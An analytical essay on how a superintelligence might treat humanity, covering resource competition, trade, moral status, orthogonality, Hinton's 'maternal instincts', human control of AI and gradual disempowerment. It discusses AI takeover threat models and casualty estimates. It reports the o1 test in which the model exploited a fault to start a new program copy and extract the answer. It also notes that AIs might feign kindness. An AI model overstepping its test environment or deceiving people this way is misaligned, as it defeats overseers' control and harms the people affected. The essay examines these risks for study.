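But ants owe their success to more than our indifference. They are tiny, breed quickly and can live under a pavement on the crumbs we drop. People need farmland, and they are large and breed slowly, like the other great apes, which have fared badly. Musk warned in an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, that when our ancestors became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the rest into very small habitats. Only about a thousand mountain gorillas are left, though people find gorillas far more interesting than ants.

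Counting ants also measures how well the species is doing rather than how safe each ant is. Builders destroy colonies every day without making ants any less common. If AIs treated us the same way, humanity might survive for a very long time, but they could destroy any particular town at any time.

People also differ from ants, which have never built a rival to humanity, in that we would already have built one superintelligence and might build another. If, as Schmidhuber reasons, a superintelligence's worst enemies are other superintelligences, it has a strong reason to watch the species that makes them, even if it finds the job tedious. It might be satisfied with stopping us from building more, but if it gave our interests no weight, it could choose whichever method was easiest.

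### When both need the same thing

A powerful party can ruin a weaker one without wishing it harm. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, died out in the early 1940s after the growing city covered most of the dunes with streets and houses. Nobody wanted to get rid of it, and butterfly collectors prized it, but the builders needed the land.

A superintelligence and people would both need energy. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose machines on Earth ran on nuclear power, started by using as much energy as humanity does now, and doubled their use every year. Nearly all that energy would end up as heat. After six years, the machines would add about 1 per cent to the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to eventually warm the planet by roughly two degrees. In under 13 years, they would add as much heat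 as the Sun does, and no one could live here.

The machines could cause this without hating us, just by continuing to ignore the planet's temperature, and most electronics can stand far more heat than wheat can. Solar panels would avoid most of the extra heat, but they would take up land, and people already farm nearly half of the world's habitable land.

### Isn't there more in space?

Schmidhuber replies that advanced AIs would leave Earth because space has more of what they need. His argument is strong on energy, since almost all of the Sun's light misses Earth. Musk told Isaacson that industry in space might one day make the economy a million times larger than today's, according to 虎嗅网. If energy use grew by the same factor and all of it stayed on Earth, it would produce more than 160 times as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, so growth on that scale would have to happen elsewhere.

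Musk already wants to put data centres in orbit. He says in Patel's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* that solar panels work about five times as well there and need no batteries. He also argues that it is easier to expand in space than on the ground, partly because nobody could get the permits to cover Nevada in panels. Space therefore appeals to Musk partly because people on Earth can still say no, but a superintelligence outside human control wouldn't need to ask for permits.

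Earth would still be useful to an AI even if there were plenty of resources elsewhere. The AI would start on Earth, where the factories and mines are, and may well take the material for its first large equipment in space from the planet too. It might do a great deal of damage before it left.

Rock and metal are also less abundant in space than sunlight. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, and most of the solar system's other planetary matter is in the giant planets, largely as hydrogen and helium. An AI that wanted metal could get plenty from asteroids, moons and Mercury without touching Earth, but if it wanted as much as possible, Earth would be one of the best sources. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would also block our sunlight unless it deliberately left a gap.

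Leaving the gap would deprive the AI of only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky responded to this point in 2024 by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was then about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is the same fraction of the total as $77 is of that fortune, yet Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. The comparison explains why an indifferent AI wouldn't leave the gap just because the loss was small. But a billionaire who cared even slightly about someone would have little reason to refuse them $77. Similarly, an AI would need only slight concern for people to leave us our sunlight, provided nothing else it wanted gave it a reason not to.

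### Interest and care

An AI may or may not find people interesting, and it may or may not care about them (have regard for their interests), which gives four cases. Two separate questions are where such care might come from and whether trade could substitute for it.

| Interested in people? | Cares about them? | Familiar example | Likely outcome for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The film crew and the penguins | The AI studies people within limits and helps them in trouble, though it may interfere too much |
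| No | Yes | The man who avoids his boring neighbour but would call him an ambulance | The AI makes room for people, mostly leaves them alone and steps in when something goes badly wrong |
| Yes | No | The biologist and her fruit flies | The AI keeps some people, or only records of them, on terms that suit its research and for as long as it has questions |
| No | No | The builders and the butterfly | People survive where they are out of the way, and lose whatever land, energy or matter the AI wants |

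If the AI cares about people, whether it finds them interesting makes only a modest difference. An interested AI would be better company and might notice problems sooner, while a bored one might give people more privacy. Either way, people would keep what they need to live.

If a superintelligence doesn't care about people, both its interest and its boredom would be dangerous. Interest would make it more likely that something human survives, but it could also lead to captivity and painful experiments. An AI with no interest in us would have little reason to make anyone suffer for long, but it would also have no reason to keep its machines out of the places where we live. Whether we should hope that it finds us interesting or dull therefore depends on whether we fear extinction or suffering more.

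Care can be partial or misdirected, though the table treats it as something an AI either has or lacks. An AI might care about people's comfort but not their freedom, which is the complaint about living as pets. It might value humanity as a whole and think little of losing a few million people. Or it might mean well but misunderstand what people want. Interest would help in that case, because the AI would have to pay attention to find out. But it wouldn't have to enjoy paying attention. If it found us tedious, it could have a simpler program listen to us, much as a son who finds his father's stories unbearable can still pay for a good nurse.

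## What reasons other than interest could lead it to keep or help people?

A superintelligence that found nothing interesting in people might still keep them if they were useful to it, if it believed it owed them something, or if it wanted them to do well. Usefulness requires the least goodwill, since even a selfish mind would keep people who supplied something it needed and couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

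### Why people don't trade with ants

A common reply to the idea that an advanced AI might trade with us is that we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that this isn't because ants have nothing to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue to a crack in a wall, or leave our kitchens when asked, and we couldn't get these services by robbing them.

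She also thinks the price would be reasonable. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A human cleaner in America, by comparison, charges about $35 an hour. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria.

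Grace thinks the reason we don't make this deal with ants is that we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and an ant may not be able to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to us, and we could keep our side of a bargain without understanding its deepest thoughts. Both sides would gain even if all we could tell the ants was that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house.

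People have put ants to work without talking to them. Chinese citrus growers, for example, have hung ants' nests in their trees for many centuries to control pests. A superintelligence might likewise get what it wanted from people by arranging their surroundings, without offering them anything they would recognise as payment.

Grace accepts that we may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do many things we can't, while AI may become able to do everything we can. She expects us to keep some niche uses for a while. Soares, replying to her in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), thinks a capable enough AI would take us apart and use the atoms to build a better trading partner. He says people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and he expects the number of cows to collapse if laboratories learn to grow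 good meat.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It* website, adds that chess programs already play better alone than with a human partner. Even if a superintelligence wanted advice from many points of view, it could design minds that varied more than people do and used less energy.

### Hot dogs, buns and upkeep

Some economists' arguments are more hopeful. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), although he thinks the principle won't save us. Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

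| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. Sylvania therefore makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, with less work than if it had made them all itself.

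Econlib, an economics website, points out that the principle doesn't determine how the two countries share the gain. At two buns per hot dog, both benefit. If Freedonia could insist on giving only 1.5 buns per hot dog, it would save four hours and Sylvania would save none.

The example also assumes that the Sylvanians will stay alive whether or not they trade. A person needs food and warmth, and a superintelligence could use the same energy for something else. Suppose the energy that supports one person yields 2 units of work if she consumes it, and 1,000 if the superintelligence spends it on machines. Each person it keeps then costs it:

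1,000 − 2 = 998 units

She has to live on what she earns, but her work is worth at most 2 units to the machine, and the energy she needs is worth 1,000. Her wages could keep her alive only if the machine had so much energy that it could get less than 2 units out of her share. If she could live on nothing, her 2 units would be a small bonus, and comparative advantage would determine which job she should do.

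When engines arrived, horses could pull as hard as ever, but on most farms their work was no longer worth their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Soares notes that many of the remaining horses are kept because people like having them.

People would be safer as owners than as workers. If they owned the sunlight that fell on their fields, they could live on it without selling their labour, provided the superintelligence respected their property. Trade alone wouldn't ensure that it did. Europeans bought furs from Native Americans for more than two centuries but also took most of their land. In Yudkowsky's terms, the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the work of the people who lived on it.

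### Would a very small amount of concern be enough?

In the same essay, Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He considers whether people could sell a superintelligence something in return for the light, and likens this to offering Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the Oreo were worth $77 to Arnault, he wouldn't pay that much, because he could buy one for less in any shop.

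He also considers whether a superintelligence might be easygoing and stop after collecting a few gigawatts. He doubts it, because companies train AI to keep trying until it solves hard problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the answer.

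This is good evidence that training produces persistence, but o1 had a goal it could finish, and a machine can work very hard at such a goal without wanting all the available sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with many goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance a little further with more energy. He also thinks that an easygoing AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work, and that the easygoing AI's developers would keep trying to build a more profitable one.

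Yudkowsky doesn't deny that a superintelligence would have enough energy to keep us alive. He calculates that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, run on 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. A much smaller solar system would be enough if the machine wanted us alive, but no amount of spare energy would save us if it didn't.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful because sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources. In a comment on Soares's essay, he guesses that killing everyone would increase those resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a slight wish to keep people alive would outweigh the gain. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would pay far more than this to protect the environment or respect gods they don't believe in. He thinks a mind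 with many untidy preferences could easily have a preference for keeping us alive. But he points out that a slight wish for people to die would be just as decisive.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly. He also worries that an AI that wanted to preserve something like humanity might replace us with an improved copy. People who set out to preserve nature might similarly change it deeply, for example by removing the suffering of wild animals.

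Ryan Greenblatt tries to put numbers on the disagreement in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that AIs have already seized nearly all power against their makers' wishes. He expects that sparing people would slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and cost well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have some small motive to spare us, either because they cared or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough:

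0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

Slight concern for people might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, or if competition with one another kept them from slowing down. They might also never act on it, as people often fail to do easy things that are low priorities. It would also do little for people who stood in the way of the takeover. Taking these risks into account, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would bring a 25 per cent chance of extinction and kill about half of all people on average.

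Greenblatt says these figures are guesses, and the answer depends mostly on the 85 per cent chance that the AI would care at least a little. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Survival might also be grim. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or store them as computer emulations, which would take even fewer resources.

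### Do greater minds count for more?

A superintelligence might also help people because it thought it ought to. How much it thought it owed us would depend on our moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter in their own right. A dog does, so kicking it wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a vase wrongs at most its owner. Most people believe that a person has higher moral status than a dog, and some philosophers have asked whether a post-human mind would likewise have higher status than a person.

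The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that a mind that reasoned better than ours probably would not have a higher moral status. On his view, anyone who can act on reasons and answer for their actions has full moral status, and everyone who passes this threshold has it equally. Similarly, a racing driver is far more skilled than a beginner, but both have the same right to use the road once they have passed the driving test. The better reasoner could be more admirable than us without its interests counting for more.

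Jeff McMahan has described a difficulty for this view. People usually explain why killing a person is worse than killing a squirrel by pointing to the person's richer mental life. If differences in mental ability matter so much below the threshold, Buchanan needs to explain why even larger differences above it wouldn't matter at all.

David DeGrazia argues that anyone who accepts a threshold of moral status between dogs and people should accept that there could be another above us. He would rather drop the idea of levels and say that every being that can feel has moral status, but that beings with different interests need different treatment. A dog has no use for a vote, for example, but it has as much interest as we do in not being burned.

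In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), Nicholas Agar argues that there are probably levels of moral status above our own, since we know of several below. He says our failure to describe a higher status is no evidence against it, because beings who lack the abilities a status requires can't properly describe those abilities, just as a dog couldn't say what makes a person more than a dog.

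This inference is weak because a series can end. We know of several sizes of coin, for example, but there is a largest one. Another paper, *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, finds it unclear why greater abilities should bring higher status, by which Agar means a stronger claim to good treatment and more protection from harm.

If Agar is right, though, the existence of greater minds could make it permissible to harm us in new ways. Many people think it acceptable to give mice a disease to save human lives, and he fears that higher beings could use us the same way. He thinks it wrong to risk creating such beings, because we have no duty to create them and their needs might outweigh ours once they exist.

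Douglas (2013) accepts that ordinary people could lose some of their protection from harm, and thinks Buchanan's reply to this worry fails. But he argues that the distribution of protection across all beings need not get worse, since the greater minds would have more of it. This may satisfy an impartial observer, but it would be little comfort to people who had lost protection.

Digital minds could have a stronger claim to resources even if everyone's moral status were equal. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Shulman and Bostrom describe possible "super-beneficiaries", which would get far more well-being than a person from the same resources. Suppose the energy that supports one person for a year could give a digital mind a thousand years of equally happy experience. Anyone who wanted to maximize total happiness would then give energy to digital minds until none was left for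 people.

A well-meaning superintelligence could therefore be dangerous if it added up well-being in this way. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01 per cent. The digital minds would hardly notice the loss, and in an economy millions of times larger than today's, people would still be very rich. A superintelligence that cared only about the total would refuse even this. It would have to give some weight to people's claims, or be unsure whether the total is all that matters, to accept the compromise.

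### How people treat animals

Our treatment of animals is the only evidence we have of how a much more capable species treats less capable ones whose feelings it recognises. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and raise many of them in conditions that would horrify the people who eat them. About half of America's laying hens still live in cages, often with less floor space each than a sheet of writing paper.

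The cages show that people don't reliably pay even slightly more to act on a concern they sincerely have. Suppose keeping hens outside cages adds two cents to the cost of an egg. Someone who eats 280 eggs a year would pay an extra $5.60, about a ten-thousandth of a $50,000 income. Most people who eat eggs would say they oppose cruelty to animals, yet many buy the cheaper ones. They often aren't thinking about hens when they shop, and no single purchase seems to change anything.

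But Christiano's argument concerns a far smaller sacrifice. A billionth of the same income is a two-hundredth of a cent, and hardly anyone would let a hen suffer to save that. People also protect some animals that have little to offer them in return. In 2022, for example, the British Parliament extended its legal recognition of animal sentience to octopuses, crabs and lobsters. The record suggests that people often help animals when the sacrifice is close to nothing, but that even a small sacrifice is often enough to stop them.

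This record is a poor guide to how an AI would behave. People eat animals because they like the taste, but a superintelligence would have no appetite for meat. People, unlike hens, could also complain in words or sign a treaty. On Buchanan's view, the comparison also fails because hens fall below the threshold that people meet.

The record is better evidence against the general claim that greater intelligence by itself makes the strong treat the weak well. People had long known that pigs feel pain when they invented the factory farm, and building it took considerable ingenuity.

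### Does intelligence bring kindness?

Some writers still hope that a great enough mind would be kind because it understood more. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh wrote in Arab News in October 2026 that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. He suggests that a superintelligence might find domination and cruelty self-defeating, and that we expect otherwise because we evolved amid scarcity and tribal conflict. But he admits he isn't using "intelligence" in the usual sense. If his meaning already includes kindness, his observation can't show that a mind good at science or strategy will be kind.

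Experiments with people support a narrower version of his hope. In 2019 Eugenio Proto and colleagues sorted volunteers by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play a game in which each player can gain by cheating a partner. When the same partners were likely to meet many times, the high-scoring groups learned to cooperate and the low-scoring groups mostly didn't. When further meetings were unlikely, neither group cooperated much. The high scorers had apparently worked out that cooperating would benefit them, which is a reason to be nice to someone who can help you later.

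Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess engine shows why this is plausible. If a programmer reversed the sign of the score, the search that finds the strongest move could find the weakest one just as well. More intelligence would help the engine reach its goal, but nothing in the search would change that goal.

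Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can object that a superintelligence, unlike a chess engine, would presumably discover that cruelty is wrong if it really is. This threatens the orthogonality thesis only if knowing that something is wrong must make a mind unwilling to do it. Human experience suggests that it need not. A con man may understand exactly why his victims think he has wronged them, and use that understanding to choose his next victim. Perhaps he doesn't fully grasp the wrongness, but then we would need a way to tell full understanding from his.

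Moral insight might not benefit us either. If the correct moral theory required everyone to maximise well-being, a superintelligence that discovered and followed it might give the energy we use to the digital minds Shulman and Bostrom describe.

The thesis allows for kind machines, since it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. We can't use it to predict which goals a particular kind of training will produce. A system that learns from human writing, and that its makers reward for being considerate, may well be more likely to care about people than a mind picked at random. If it does care, the cause will be its training, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't have been enough.

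### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI companies to give AI something like "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people. He proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He compared living with a superintelligence to the relationship between a baby and its mother, who does a great deal for the baby although she is far more capable. The Digital Speaker's *The Godfather of AI Says Obedience Won’t Save Us* reports that he expects attempts to keep AI obedient to fail because the machines will be clever enough to get round them.

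"If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," Hinton said, in a report carried by ABC 17 News. He also argued that most caring AIs wouldn't want to remove their instinct to care, because they wouldn't want us to die. This argument is sound, since a mind has reason to protect the aims it already has, but it helps only if the AI already cares in the right way. Hinton admitted that it isn't clear how to achieve that technically.

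Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea a simplified version of one he had long advocated. According to The Decoder, he would build AI that could act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails. These would include empathy, subservience to humans, and many simple rules, such as not running people over. Subservience is close to the obedience that Hinton has given up on, so the two men disagree more than LeCun suggested.

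The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a mother's care depends on hormones and other biology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie, which reports his view, adds that a machine could only simulate caring and might stop if its incentives changed. The lack of hormones doesn't seem decisive, because a machine might protect people reliably without feeling anything. The risk that it would stop is more serious, but biological mothers carry that risk too. In many species, including our own, some abandon newborns when food is short or they have no help.

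Instincts can also attach to the wrong thing. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its size, even though the chick has pushed the warbler's own young out of the nest. The chick's gaping mouth and rapid calls trigger the same response as a nest full of young warblers. An AI with an instinct to care for anything that smiled or sounded helpless might likewise prefer an artificial creature that smiled more or sounded more helpless than people do. Its designers would have to make it care about people themselves, not just the signs it had learned to recognise them by.

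Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that protects people's dignity and agency. A good mother gradually lets her child make its own decisions because she expects it to grow up. People would never catch up with a superintelligence, so a machine with a mother's feelings might make their decisions indefinitely. Hinton could answer that this is better than extinction, and that an AI that cared about us would at least want to know if we hated being treated as babies.

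### Do they bow back?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the reverse question of how humans should treat AIs in his 2024 essay "Gentleness and the artificial Other". He thinks that treating them only as tools or competitors overlooks the possibility that they are fellow creatures. His model is the film *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the diver Craig Foster visits an octopus almost every day and waits for her to reach out and touch him. Carlsmith would like people to approach new minds with the same patience, and to be suspicious when they catch themselves dismissing one as "just" statistics, because he thinks the word often expresses boredom rather than knowledge.

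He sets this beside another film, *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell sang to the bears and told them he loved them. In 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who directed the film, saw only "a half-bored interest in food" in the bears' faces, and no kinship. Carlsmith feels some sympathy for any mind that finds itself in the same universe as he does, and would bow to it for that reason, but he asks whether such minds bow back.

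He expects AIs to be harder to read than bears because training will have made them seem human, and some may have reasons to appear more human than they are. Unlike bears, they will also understand us very well. This would let a kind AI help us better than any person could, but it would also let an unkind one pretend to be kind for as long as that was useful to it.

The gentleness Carlsmith recommends toward AIs doesn't depend on getting anything in return, so the risk that they respond badly is no reason to be cruel to them. But gentleness isn't a safety measure, and it is compatible with taking precautions. Treadwell could have carried bear spray and put an electric fence around his camp without loving the bears any less, but he refused to do either.

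## What could become of humanity among post-human minds?

Even if a superintelligence cared about people, that would not settle who ran the world. It might take orders from people, look after them, help them become like itself, or take their place. Each of these futures has serious advocates, and more than one could happen at once. For example, some people might turn themselves into post-human minds while others lived on as before.

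### Keeping charge of cleverer minds

People could stay in charge if developers built machines that follow instructions and accept correction, and if human institutions kept the authority to instruct them. *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One* (Romero, 2023) paraphrases LeCun as saying that people will control the superintelligence and it will serve them. The idea isn't absurd, since the owner of a firm can direct engineers who are much cleverer than she is. But she can rely on courts, rival engineers and the engineers' need for a salary, and none of these would restrain a superintelligence in the same way.

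In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find the same assumption in what they call the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first country or company with a superintelligence to become strong enough to disarm everyone else. People who expect extinction largely agree with them about how fast AI will advance, but don't believe its operators could keep control.

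The arrangement would last only if the machines kept accepting orders after they had redesigned themselves. People would also have to understand enough to give sensible orders, although no one could read the whole computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They would have to keep using their authority even when a rival gained an advantage by handing its decisions to machines.

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long period. If people have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control for good, their chance of still being in charge after a century is:

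0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If human control of obedient machines had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.07 per cent. The risk might fall with experience, as it has in aviation, and obedient machines could help guard against disobedient ones. But it would have to fall far below the level people would accept for a single year.

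"People in charge" could also mean very few people. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse his orders, but with obedient machines he would need hardly anyone. Controlling the machines would then protect humanity from AI, but most people would still need protection from whoever gave the orders.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), objects to permanent control of AI on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and that they might eventually assert themselves as our successors. His comparison to slavery holds only if the machines have interests that their work goes against, in which case permanent control would be a lasting injustice.

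Handing over some control could also be the better choice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand control to AI that shares our aims could be a grave mistake. A pilot doesn't make her passengers safer by insisting on landing by hand in thick fog. But she can switch the autopilot off on the next flight, while a society that had let machines make its decisions for fifty years might find it much harder to take back control.

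### Losing influence without a fight

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as institutions come to need people less. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems depend on people. People also steer the systems on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but their choices carry more weight because they do the work and pay the taxes.

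Firms need workers, and workers' spending influences what firms produce. Once AI does a job more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses customers to firms that switch. People then earn a smaller share of all income and have less influence over production. They need not become poorer at first. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 10,000, while people's spending grows from 100 to 300. They are three times richer but direct only 3 per cent of production. If the machines or their owners want the same land and energy, they can easily outbid everyone else.

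Culture has always depended on people to remember and repeat it, so customs that ruined their followers tended to die out. If AI systems write most of the stories and choose who sees them, ideas could spread without benefiting people. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the whole process, because it gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social-media algorithms have already made politics more radical and shifted elections. Experiments suggest a weaker effect. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. After three months, their political attitudes had hardly changed, though a test that short can't rule out slower effects.

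Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so citizens can put pressure on them by refusing to pay or serve. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would need its citizens much less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to those funded by oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. But Saudis and Omanis cannot replace their rulers, so the comparison works better as a warning about lost influence than about lost income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a great deal.

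As a remedy, the same paper proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to be passed while governments still have a reason to care about voters. The tax could pay for people's needs, but it would also worsen the problem it is meant to solve, the state's dependence on AI for its income.

Each loss would make the others worse. People with less money have less influence on politics, a government that needs them less has less reason to protect their incomes, and a culture made by machines may make both changes seem normal. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue, but real power has moved to algorithms whose recommendations representatives always approve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that surviving people would be permanently disempowered only if they also had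 no realistic way to regain their influence.

Even if every firm's AI did exactly what the firm asked, competition between firms would still push people out. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough to align each system with its makers' intentions. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Could people stop the slide?

In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, the podcast host Rob Wiblin objected that if people own all the AIs, they receive all the profits, so humanity as a whole loses no income. This is true of the total, but a delivery driver with no shares would get none of the profits unless the government gave her some, and by then the government would need her support less. Duvenaud also thinks competition would create a race to the bottom even if each person's AI served them perfectly.

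Another objection is that people would have time to respond to a slow loss of influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that they could study it as it happened, with AI's help, whereas a sudden AI takeover might leave no chance to act once it became obvious. In reply, *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* points to climate change, where governments have done too little even though scientists agree on the danger. It also doubts that AI advisers would help most people much politically before AI was capable enough to disempower them.

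Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like Kulveit's leave out conflict. These accounts include feedback that makes each loss worse but none that slows it, and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, and differences between countries, to divert or even reverse the trend. He also thinks the largest upheaval may come before any superintelligence exists, because people will act on their fear or hope of one.

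Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. A strike is much less of a threat to an employer who has already replaced the workers. His objection therefore gives more reason for hope about the next few years than about a world in which AI can already do every job.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large test of a related idea in individuals, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. If 800 million people, roughly ChatGPT's weekly users,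 each had one conversation a week, that rate would still allow for up to 800,000 severe cases of a given kind.

In one pattern, users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude gave them exact wording and advice such as waiting three to four hours before replying, and they apparently sent the texts with little or no change. Some people who sent AI-written messages later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants.

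In feedback that users sent between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common. The people who send feedback may have changed, so this doesn't prove that Claude was getting worse. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, which supports Kulveit's claim that people could give up influence willingly. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, including Duvenaud, also worked on Kulveit's paper.

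The study measures single conversations, so it can't show whether institutions are becoming less dependent on people. Researchers could test that more directly by checking whether governments become less responsive to voters as wage taxes make up a smaller share of their revenue.

### Living in the Culture

People who had lost their influence might still live very well. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that Iain M. Banks's Culture novels offer the best picture of the future, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. Ferguson reports in *AI’s Future Looks More Like Sci-Fi Than History* that Musk openly credited Banks with his ideas about the effects of AI. Banks, a Scottish novelist, imagined a civilisation of thirty trillion people in which artificial intelligences called Minds run the great ships and the ring-shaped worlds where most people live. Nobody has to work, hardly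 anyone commits a crime, and people can change their sex, switch off pain and live about as long as they like.

The arrangement depends on how the Minds' predecessors designed them. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks explains that the AIs are built to want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thinking. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull jobs, so nobody is exploited. He thinks such an AI would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake eater would not be bored, so Banks's argument applies only to minds designed to want variety.

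In Banks's history, cooperation also began out of need. The first ships and habitats were fighting for independence, and everyone on board depended on each other and on the machines to stay alive. The cooperation continued after the technology became routine. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose their place once nobody needs them, whereas Banks assumes that goodwill can outlast the need that first encouraged it. Children, for example, often look after parents who can no longer do anything for them. But evolution and upbringing prepare children to love their parents, and someone would have to build an equivalent into the machines.

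The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* objects that all power stays with the Minds. A Mind watches over everyone in its care. People can tell it to stop listening, but they have to take its word that it has. The Minds also invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. People stop inviting a murderer to social gatherings, and a small robot follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again.

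The Minds also make mistakes. In *Look to Windward*, they secretly promote equality among the Chelgrians, a people with a strict caste system, and cause a civil war that kills billions. The New Atlantis infers that the Minds may be good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else.

The Culture's citizens have some say. In Banks's account, anyone can call a vote on any issue, and when the Culture went to war with a rival civilisation, the people and Minds who objected broke away. But nobody could force the Minds to honour a vote they disliked. If they ignored one, the citizens could appeal only to other Minds. On Pettit's view of freedom, this makes the citizens unfree, however rarely a Mind overrules them.

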